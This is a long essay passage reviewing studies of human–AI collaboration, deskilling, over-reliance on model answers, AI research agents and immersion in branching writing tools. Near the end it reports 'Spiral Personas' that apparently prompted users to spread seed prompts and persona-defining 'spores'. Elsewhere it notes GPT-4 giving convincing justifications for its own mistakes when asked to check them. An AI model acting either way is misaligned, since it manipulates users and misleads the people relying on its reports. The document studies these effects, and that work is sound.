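*Cyborg Periods*, a February 2023 post from the ACS research group, describes synergy between people and AI as a stage that a field passes through. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, the two perform about equally well but have different strengths, so together they beat either alone. In the AI period, the AI is so much stronger that a person adds nothing or gets in the way. The post placed alignment research in the human period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess in the AI period. It notes that some fields may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period.

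According to the post, chess had a cyborg period before engines, the programs that choose moves, became dominant. One reader doubted that people had become useless even now, arguing that a player can always accept the engine's move, so the pair should never do worse than the engine alone. Someone replied that the money needed to hire a top player would probably achieve more if spent on computing power, and that games at this level mostly end in draws. The thread didn't settle the question, partly because engines and human–engine teams earn their ratings in different contests.

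Another commenter defined three periods by how a project would best spend a budget of $1,000. In the human period, the best plan is to spend it all on people, and in the AI period, all on AI. In the cyborg period, the best plan is to spend it on both, and this would still be true if the price of either changed tenfold.

The comment also explains why being free to accept the engine's move doesn't fully protect the team. The person has to recognise the rare cases in which their own judgement is better. For questions with a right answer, some simple algebra shows how demanding this becomes. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

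team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

The person helps only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). When the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than 2.7 times *s*. When it is right 99 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *s*, so someone who corrects half the mistakes has to spoil fewer than one right answer in 198. A person who is as good at the job as before can therefore start making the results worse because the AI has improved.

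### What a hundred experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table shows the average differences in standard deviations. A positive number means the team did better.

| Team compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
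| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows fit the stages argument well, since teams beat both the person and the AI where people were still better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where it was better.

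One of the pooled studies shows both outcomes with the same set-up. An AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. Together, they scored 69 per cent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, better than either alone. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes on the birds and changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers on the reviews to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves.

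Most of these experiments are unlike a session in Loom. About 85 per cent of the results came from decisions among fixed options, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems the AI gave its input and the person made the final choice. Creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended, are much closer to cyborgism. Their average effect was positive and significantly better than that for decisions, but it rests on only 34 results and is compatible with no gain. The meta-analysis also leaves out anything that only a team can do, which might include Janus's 10,000-page tree of stories, because it required a score for the person and the AI each working alone.

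Designers often add explanations of the AI's advice and statements of how confident it was, but neither made a significant difference. Dividing the work in advance might help more, but only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

The results varied greatly, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular case. In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 case descriptions, mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone because people and machines made different mistakes. But a group can pool separate diagnoses without anyone steering a model, so the study supports second opinions more than it supports cyborgism.

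### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment that shows how people working with a model can do worse than people working alone. In June 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of them had 18 tasks connected with inventing a new product, which suited GPT-4 well. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better answers than those without it.

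The other half had to solve a business problem from figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen this problem because GPT-4 was bad at it. Without AI, 84 per cent of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 71 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the introduction. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance, but it is no evidence that a little training in prompts protects people from a model's errors. Although consultants with both GPT-4 and the introduction were wrong more often than those without AI, they finished in 26 minutes on average, against 38, and their answers scored higher for coherence.

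This half of the experiment shows that a capable person can do worse with a model, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose the task to show this effect. The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so the gains on the product tasks are augmentation but may not be synergy.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a problem of this kind. Exactly 244 people used GPT-4 on the harder task, so these are almost certainly the same people. The researchers identified three styles of work from the consultants' nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model. Cyborgs, 60 per cent of the group, used GPT-4 throughout. They decided what needed doing but let the model decide much of how to do it, then challenged its results. Centaurs, 14 per cent, decided both what to do and how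 to do it, and asked GPT-4 for help with particular points. The remaining 27 per cent (the figures are rounded) were "self-automators", who handed over the whole problem.

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt, and 44 per cent of them changed nothing in the answer.

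Centaurs were the most accurate. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but GPT-4's arguments sometimes led them to accept wrong answers. Some asked it to check its work, as careful users are supposed to do, and it gave convincing justifications for the mistake. Centaurs who used a spreadsheet could check answers without relying on the model.

The researchers use "cyborg" differently from Kees and janus, so the study isn't quite a verdict against cyborgism. Kees and janus require that only the human steers, and the centaurs meet that standard better than the consultants whom the researchers call cyborgs. Those consultants do share janus's constant back-and-forth with the model. The study suggests that this is the riskier part when a problem has one right answer and the person has no independent way to check it.

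The consultants chose their own styles, though, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because the best analysts preferred to do their own analysis. There were also only about 34 centaurs, 14 per cent of the 244 consultants. And although they were the most accurate of the three groups, they may not have done better than the consultants without AI, 84 per cent of whom were right.

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with the models of late 2026. A better model would get more of the old tasks right, but the team's score may not rise as much, because people may put in less effort when the AI is good. The HBS AI Institute draws this lesson from a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI assistance that recruiters received.

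### Better stories that are more alike

Language models may help individual fiction writers but harm fiction as a whole. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. Then 600 readers made 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. Readers found the stories that drew on AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

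Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A writer whose stories improve has good reason to keep using the model, which narrows the range of stories further. No single writer would notice the narrowing, because she sees only her own improved story.

Their writers received ideas and then wrote the stories themselves, which is nearly the reverse of Loom, where the model writes and the person chooses. A person working in Loom makes dozens of choices, and two people with different tastes would probably end up on very different branches from the same opening paragraph. Cyborgism may therefore produce less similar stories than a list of suggestions does. This is a guess, and it is less likely to hold for tuned models, whose continuations differ less from one another.

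### Research from GPT-3 to 2026

Kees and janus cared most about using models for research. The evidence from the early years is janus's testimony that GPT-3 helped mostly indirectly. *Cyborgism* gives examples. In 2020, janus was already writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. Most people recognised the technique's value about two years later. The ideas in *Simulators* also came from long sessions with GPT-3, though the model helped little with writing the essay. Janus credits the same habit with making it possible to notice odd behaviour, such as the details of mode collapse.

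These are real achievements for someone trying to understand language models, but they don't carry over to other subjects. A chemist who spends six months with GPT-3 would also learn about GPT-3 rather than about chemistry. janus also had no comparison, so someone who spent as many hours studying the model another way might have learned as much.

janus also said it had become a running joke that, whenever a collaborator suggested something, janus would reply that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months before. If that is accurate, they had plenty of ideas, and the hard part was telling which ones deserved a month's work.

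By late 2026, models could do much more than make suggestions. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Earlier methods had come extremely close to this speed, but closing the gap had been a major open problem for decades.

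The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers' account of how they developed their argument. They say the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

By the 2023 definition this is delegation, the opposite of cyborgism. The people presumably chose the problem and certainly judged the result, but the model steered the work in between. It is also hard to argue that they would have reached the result sooner by choosing each paragraph, since Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had spent roughly two years on the same problem.

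Even verification may soon not need a person. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. That proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, said the text read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

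A test of open-ended research from the same year went very differently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and control of personas in language models. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect a change in the character of its data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

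They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, nearly all without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do next. Both began with sensible hypotheses, much like the original researchers', then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they were right. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after 5. Both stopped with more than half their budget for Claude unspent.

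More criticism would not obviously have helped the agents. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it pointed out that the personas agent had picked its traits by hand. But it listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

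Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. Stronger models have since appeared. The main gap for cyborgism is that no one tried a third condition, in which a researcher spends an hour a day steering the agent. The agent fell short alone, but the experiment doesn't show that a team would have succeeded.

### What the person still adds

The difference between the spanning-tree paper and the two rejected ones probably comes largely from how easily their results can be checked. A model can try many approaches to a proof, and a person or program can tell when one works. No such check exists for whether a hypothesis deserved a better test, and there a person still seems to add a valuable sense of which objection matters most.

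She may not need to add it often. In the personas run, a researcher who checked in after five hours could have insisted that the agents test the other methods. But saying so once might not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless an assistant agent judged that they had done enough, and the agents still cut the exploration short. This kind of work seems to need more than a single instruction at the start, but less intervention than Janus's habit of choosing at least once a paragraph.

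People also add understanding, or at least they are the ones who need it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that it may take years to understand the proofs that AI companies are now releasing, so Khanna, Putterman and Song made a real contribution by simplifying and clarifying. Models did this poorly in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where both graders complained about impenetrable prose even after the agents had rewritten their papers to be more accessible. But models could well learn to explain, and a person who contributes only explanation has a weak claim to be steering.

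People's most durable contribution is deciding what the work is for. A comment on *Cyborg Periods* points out that people who supply preferences and feedback remain valuable even when AI does everything else better. Unlike a chess player, who can't redefine winning, a novelist decides what would count as a success. A model working alone might write a story that most readers prefer but that could still be wrong for her book.

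The blogger Constantin Gonzalez, in *Thinking with Claude*, makes a similar case for writing that has to sound like its author. When he delegates an article to Claude, the draft is often correct but doesn't sound like him. He gets closer by arguing with Claude at length, letting it write a draft and then explaining everything that is wrong with it. He types 40 per cent or more of the words in these sessions, compared with 10 to 20 per cent when he delegates. He hasn't tested the method on anyone else, but he can judge better than most people whether a paragraph sounds like him.

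## What reliance does to skill and judgement

Gonzalez can tell when Claude's draft doesn't sound like him, presumably because he has written a great deal without Claude. Someone who always uses a model while learning to write might never develop that ability, and Gonzalez might lose his.

Over-reliance can harm people in several ways, and each needs different evidence. The simplest harm is accepting a wrong answer. To measure it, researchers must know which answers are wrong and compare people who saw them with people who had no advice. People can also fail to learn something that working alone would have taught them. To detect this, researchers must test them later without the model and give the same test to people who practised without it. The hardest harm to establish is losing a skill the person already had. Researchers must measure the skill before the person starts using AI and again,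 without AI, after months of use. They also need a similar group that never used AI, because skills change for other reasons too.

Two well-known studies from 2025 fall short of these standards. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported less mental effort when they used AI, but self-reported effort doesn't measure ability. Kosmyna and colleagues studied brain activity in a small group of people writing essays, some with ChatGPT. Readers dispute what the results mean, since lower activity could reflect declining ability or just an easier task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) classes the survey as correlational evidence and lists the essay study among those with small samples.

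Better studies exist, but they are short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. It also notes that usage data cover far more people but don't record what they learn. Nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning across a population.

### Accepting wrong answers

A pen and a notebook cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10p, but many people say 20p. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles like this, each with a tempting wrong answer. In its laboratory study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, always with a short explanation.

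People opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did and its answer was wrong, they adopted it 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved in this study and in a later online study of 450 people, about half of whom received rewards and immediate feedback. The two middle columns include puzzles where people could have opened the chat but didn't.

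| Study | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36% |
| Online, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Online, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. If people solve a share *N* of the puzzles alone, *R* when the AI is right and *W* when it is wrong, then access to the AI leaves their average score unchanged when the AI's reliability is

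(*N* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

In the laboratory, an assistant that was right only 36 per cent of the time would have done no harm on average, assuming people treated it the same way. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following a model that is usually right can therefore be sensible. But the break-even point rises with a person's ability. It was 53 per cent for people given rewards and feedback, who solved more puzzles unaided, and it could be much higher for an expert.

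People were also poor at telling when the AI had misled them. In the laboratory, those with access to the AI were more confident in their answers than those without it (77 per cent against 65), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

Professionals make the same mistake in their own field. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the figures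 don't show how often this happens in hospitals. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI system.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. Ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a researcher who asks a model how her plan might fail and gets eight good objections may not look for others that the model missed.

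### Failing to learn

The largest trial took place in a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes through four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a version with input from teachers that gives students hints instead of answers.

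AI helped students during practice, but when the researchers took it away, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor avoided most of this loss. It differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its input from teachers, so the trial can't show which mattered more. Avoiding a loss also doesn't mean that students learned more with the tutor than with a textbook.

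In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

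The gap was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on debugging (finding and fixing faults). Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, so people seem to have learned what they practised. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group would remember a month later.

Liu and colleagues tested whether using AI affects people's persistence as well as their performance. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 people worked through 11 problems, with some people using GPT-5 and the others working alone. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. They also skipped slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. In a similar experiment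 with 168 people and reading questions, the AI group solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. The earlier fractions experiment found a larger gap, but its rules for excluding people probably kept more weak participants in the AI group.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants could already do simple fractions. The AI group's results may reflect a missed warm-up more than a lost ability. Pay didn't depend on right answers either, so participants lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison. If that is true, each use of AI makes the next more tempting, but nobody retested the participants, even an hour later.

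### Losing a skill once held

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Software can flag suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without this software in the three months before their clinics introduced it with those they did without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that, across 1,443 examinations, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

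That is a worrying drop on a measure that matters to patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and three months is short enough that a change in the mix of patients could have affected the result.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after. The software raised inexperienced doctors' rate from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used it. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 per cent, but nearly all of the increase from the first period disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had performed the examinations,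 so there is no clear evidence that their own skill improved.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using the software. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it, because it didn't raise their detection rate even while they had it. In that case, their results are weak evidence about people who do rely on AI.

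Nothing comparable exists for writing or research. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), some writers said they had let skills such as proofreading lapse because AI now did the work, and others had stopped learning new ones. Programmers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less with AI. Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly thought their learning had become shallower. These accounts show what people have stopped practising, but not how much worse they would now be at it. Letting a skill lapse may also be reasonable. A novelist loses little by no longer formatting manuscripts by hand, but cyborgism depends on the novelist still being able to tell why a scene drags.

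### Which habits protected people

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted most of those with AI into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
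| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as programmers without AI. Asking questions in order to understand seems to have preserved learning, even when AI wrote the code.

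The programmers who kept asking the AI to fix or check their work sent it 5 to 15 messages each, and they were both the slowest group and the worst at the quiz. On the surface, their sessions were the most like janus's constant back-and-forth with a model, but janus makes a choice each time, whereas they left the assistant to find out what was wrong. What a person does between messages probably matters more for learning than how many they send.

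Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fraction problems. People who mostly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI.

But in both studies people chose their own habits, and those choices can reflect ability or motivation. In the fractions experiment, people who had access to GPT-5 but said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent of the problems, 12 points more than the comparison group. Neither group had help, so the gap can't be an effect of AI, yet it is as large as the gap between the comparison group and the people who asked for answers. The pretest found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy questions.

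The case for cyborg practice is that choosing and editing exercise a person's judgement. A writer in Loom has to decide what is wrong with seven continuations, then do it again for the next paragraph. The researchers who studied consultants using GPT-4 say in Fortune (2026) that people who worked with it throughout, whom they call cyborgs, kept their expertise and gained skill with AI, while those who handed over the whole problem gained neither. They base this on how people worked on one task, which is much weaker evidence than a test of skill before and after. If people learn what they practise, as the Trio quiz suggests, a Loom user should stay good at recognising a strong paragraph but may get worse at writing one from nothing.

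The case against is that fluent collaboration can make a shared mistake hard to see. Suppose all eight continuations of a paper's argument assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. The researcher can use her judgement to compare their style, pick the clearest and tighten its wording, yet never question the assumption, which matters more. The consultants had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4 to check its work and it defended the mistake. Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may mistake an AI's reasoning for their own, which seems especially likely for someone who has edited every line of it.

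Both cases are plausible, and no published experiment seems to have tested people's skills before and after months of working in Loom. For now, the better-supported view is that choosing among a model's outputs helps when the person can check her choice by some means other than how well it reads. A novelist can judge a sentence by how it reads, but that test won't reveal a false premise in a paper on AI safety.

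### Knowing enough to steer

A heading in *The Compleat Cybornaut* reads "GPTs augment sapience, they don't cure ignorance". A researcher new to a field struggles to write the opening prompt, spot invented results and decide what to ask next. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes this as closer to a feature than a bug, because it leaves the planning to the human. It also expresses hope for a library of ready-made prompts for different fields, but that would help only with writing the opening prompt.

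An economic model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) makes the problem more precise. It ranks problems by difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* can solve everything up to *x* alone, and with AI everything up to

*x* + *r* × (1 − *x*)

where *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI adds. The worker can't independently verify solutions to problems harder than *x*. The share of solvable problems that she has to take on trust is therefore

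*r* × (1 − *x*) / (*x* + *r* × (1 − *x*))

If *r* is 0.5, a novice with *x* = 0.2 can solve problems up to 0.6 with the AI, but must take two-thirds of the solutions on trust. An expert with *x* = 0.8 can solve problems up to 0.9 and verify all but a ninth of the solutions. The novice gains more from the AI but is less able to catch its mistakes.

This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and it is too pessimistic where checking is easier than solving, as it often is with programs. But it shows how the harms can reinforce one another. If relying on AI keeps *x* from rising, the novice will be no better at checking its answers next year, while a stronger AI, with a higher *r*, increases the share she has to take on trust.

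### Safeguards, tested and untested

Giving hints instead of answers has the best support, because Bastani and colleagues compared the two in a randomised trial and then tested participants without AI. Prompts that make a model ask questions have the same aim, but have produced weaker results on longer tasks.

Rewards and feedback helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's online study. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they overrode it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. But the rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with that higher solo score, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, against 12 for people without rewards and feedback.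 The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and writers rarely get such immediate, clear feedback on each paragraph.

More time may help too. In another of their studies, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. When those people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without a time limit.

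Training people about AI has not proved enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Explaining an AI's advice doesn't reliably protect people either. Explanations made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people spot errors.

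Other safeguards are so far only recommendations. Anthropic mentions learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test them. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will do much while an immediate answer remains tempting. Shen and Tamkin's early pilots support this doubt, since between a quarter and a third of the people asked to work without AI used it anyway. The students in Turkey used the tutor on laptops they received for the trial, whereas a writer at home can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

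Sánchez favours forming a view before consulting the system, then checking any disagreement instead of deferring to the system. He also proposes that hospitals study whether regularly testing doctors' unaided skill would improve safety. A novelist could similarly write one scene a month without the model and give it to an editor, unlabelled, along with scenes she wrote before she started using one.

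## Immersion, attachment and who is in control

A novelist can test whether she still writes well alone by writing a scene without the model, but it is harder for her to tell whether she is in control while she uses it. Kees and janus say that in a cyborg only the human steers. They describe thinking as a journey of many small steps, which a person directs by nudging it at critical points according to their preferences.

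One reader replied that the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that nobody knows how to tell whether the person still controls the combination. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested that a loss of control would look more like a new set of goals that neither person nor machine had before than a struggle between them. Kees and janus's defenders agreed that the question was critical, since keeping the human in control was the whole point.

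One objection is that the model also steers the writing, most visibly through the options it offers. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother over who should look after their mother. She types two paragraphs of a letter to him in Loom and asks for eight continuations. Their tones range from icy to funny to tearful, but all eight are written as if he has behaved badly. She picks the kindest and carries on, having chosen the letter's tone without deciding who is to blame.

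The blame may come from her own angry opening or, with a tuned model, from training. Either way, her control over this feature depends on how often the model writes the alternative. If each continuation blames the brother with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of the eight does not is

1 − *p*^8

This is over 99 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 57 per cent when it is 0.9, and only 8 per cent when it is 0.99. Whatever the value of *p*, she can type a fairer sentence herself, but only if she notices that all the options share an assumption.

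Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) offer a more general standard in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. By this standard, the woman isn't disempowered by sending words she didn't write if they express what she believes on reflection. Losing a skill doesn't disempower her either, unless she needs it to form accurate beliefs or act on her values. The standard is sensible but hard to apply, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. The best evidence is often regret, which comes after she has sent the letter.

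### When the boundary disappears

Early users warned that this way of working could harm them. One reader of *Cyborgism*, who had once built a similar branching system, described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller and feels that the game character is part of them. Someone that immersed can be hurt by what a character says, and a character may say anything to which the model assigns a probability above zero. The reader also warned that users could lose sleep, especially those who feel responsible for saving the world. They added that a model will continue negative thoughts, and advised steering towards solutions instead of getting stuck on a bleak branch.

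*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes something similar among 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. In its interviews, the same systems intensified users' existing emotional states, which helped some users and harmed others.

Other people valued the immersion. One commenter said they had felt most completely themselves while mixing their thoughts with AI Dungeon's output. Janus had felt this too, and had designed interfaces to produce it.

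But janus argued that Loom also gives some protection. In a chat window, a character gives one reply, and a reader can easily take it as what the character really thinks. In Loom, the same character may forgive the reader in one branch and insult them in another, so each reply is plainly one possibility among many. Janus reported being less affected by generated text than by the same words from a person, though still affected by things that felt true. Janus had spent at least hundreds of hours with models and didn't think it had done any psychological harm, but advised that only healthy, resilient people work this way.

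No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing several continuations protects people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see either one continuation or eight at a time for a month, then comparing how attached they became. The argument is plausible for a base model whose continuations contradict one another. It is weaker for a tuned model, because people may mistake eight replies that all blame the brother for independent confirmation.

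A later discussion on LessWrong raised a subtler danger, that people who spend a long time with models start to overrate what the models write. One participant said the output often expresses a pattern that only the person who prompted it fully knows, so it means more to that person than to anyone else. Another, who had spent a lot of time analysing model output as literature, said the effect wore off after enough promising leads came to nothing. He also thought people who "go crazy" from talking to models are more likely to be loud about it than those who don't. If the effect is real, it weakens the judgement that curation depends on. Showing the text to someone who took no part in the session would be an easy check.

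### Personas whose users spread them

Ordinary chatbots lack Loom's protection, and one persona can continue for months if the software carries over information from earlier conversations. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes personas that seemed to spread from one user to another. She searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found almost no cases before January 2025 and a rapid increase from the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to involve ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

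In a typical case, a user announced that their AI had "awakened" and began posting long texts it had written about consciousness, recursion and spirals, which is why Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. Many users then took up a project, often at what looked like the persona's prompting. Some published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of text that define one persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation or a different model. Spores are much like megaprompts, and people make them for the same reason that one Claude user kept 24,000 words of the model's notes.

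A seed can work like any other persona prompt, and a user who likes the result has a reason to post the seed again. Conversations about an AI's own nature also tend to cause persona drift, which would make such a character easier to bring out.

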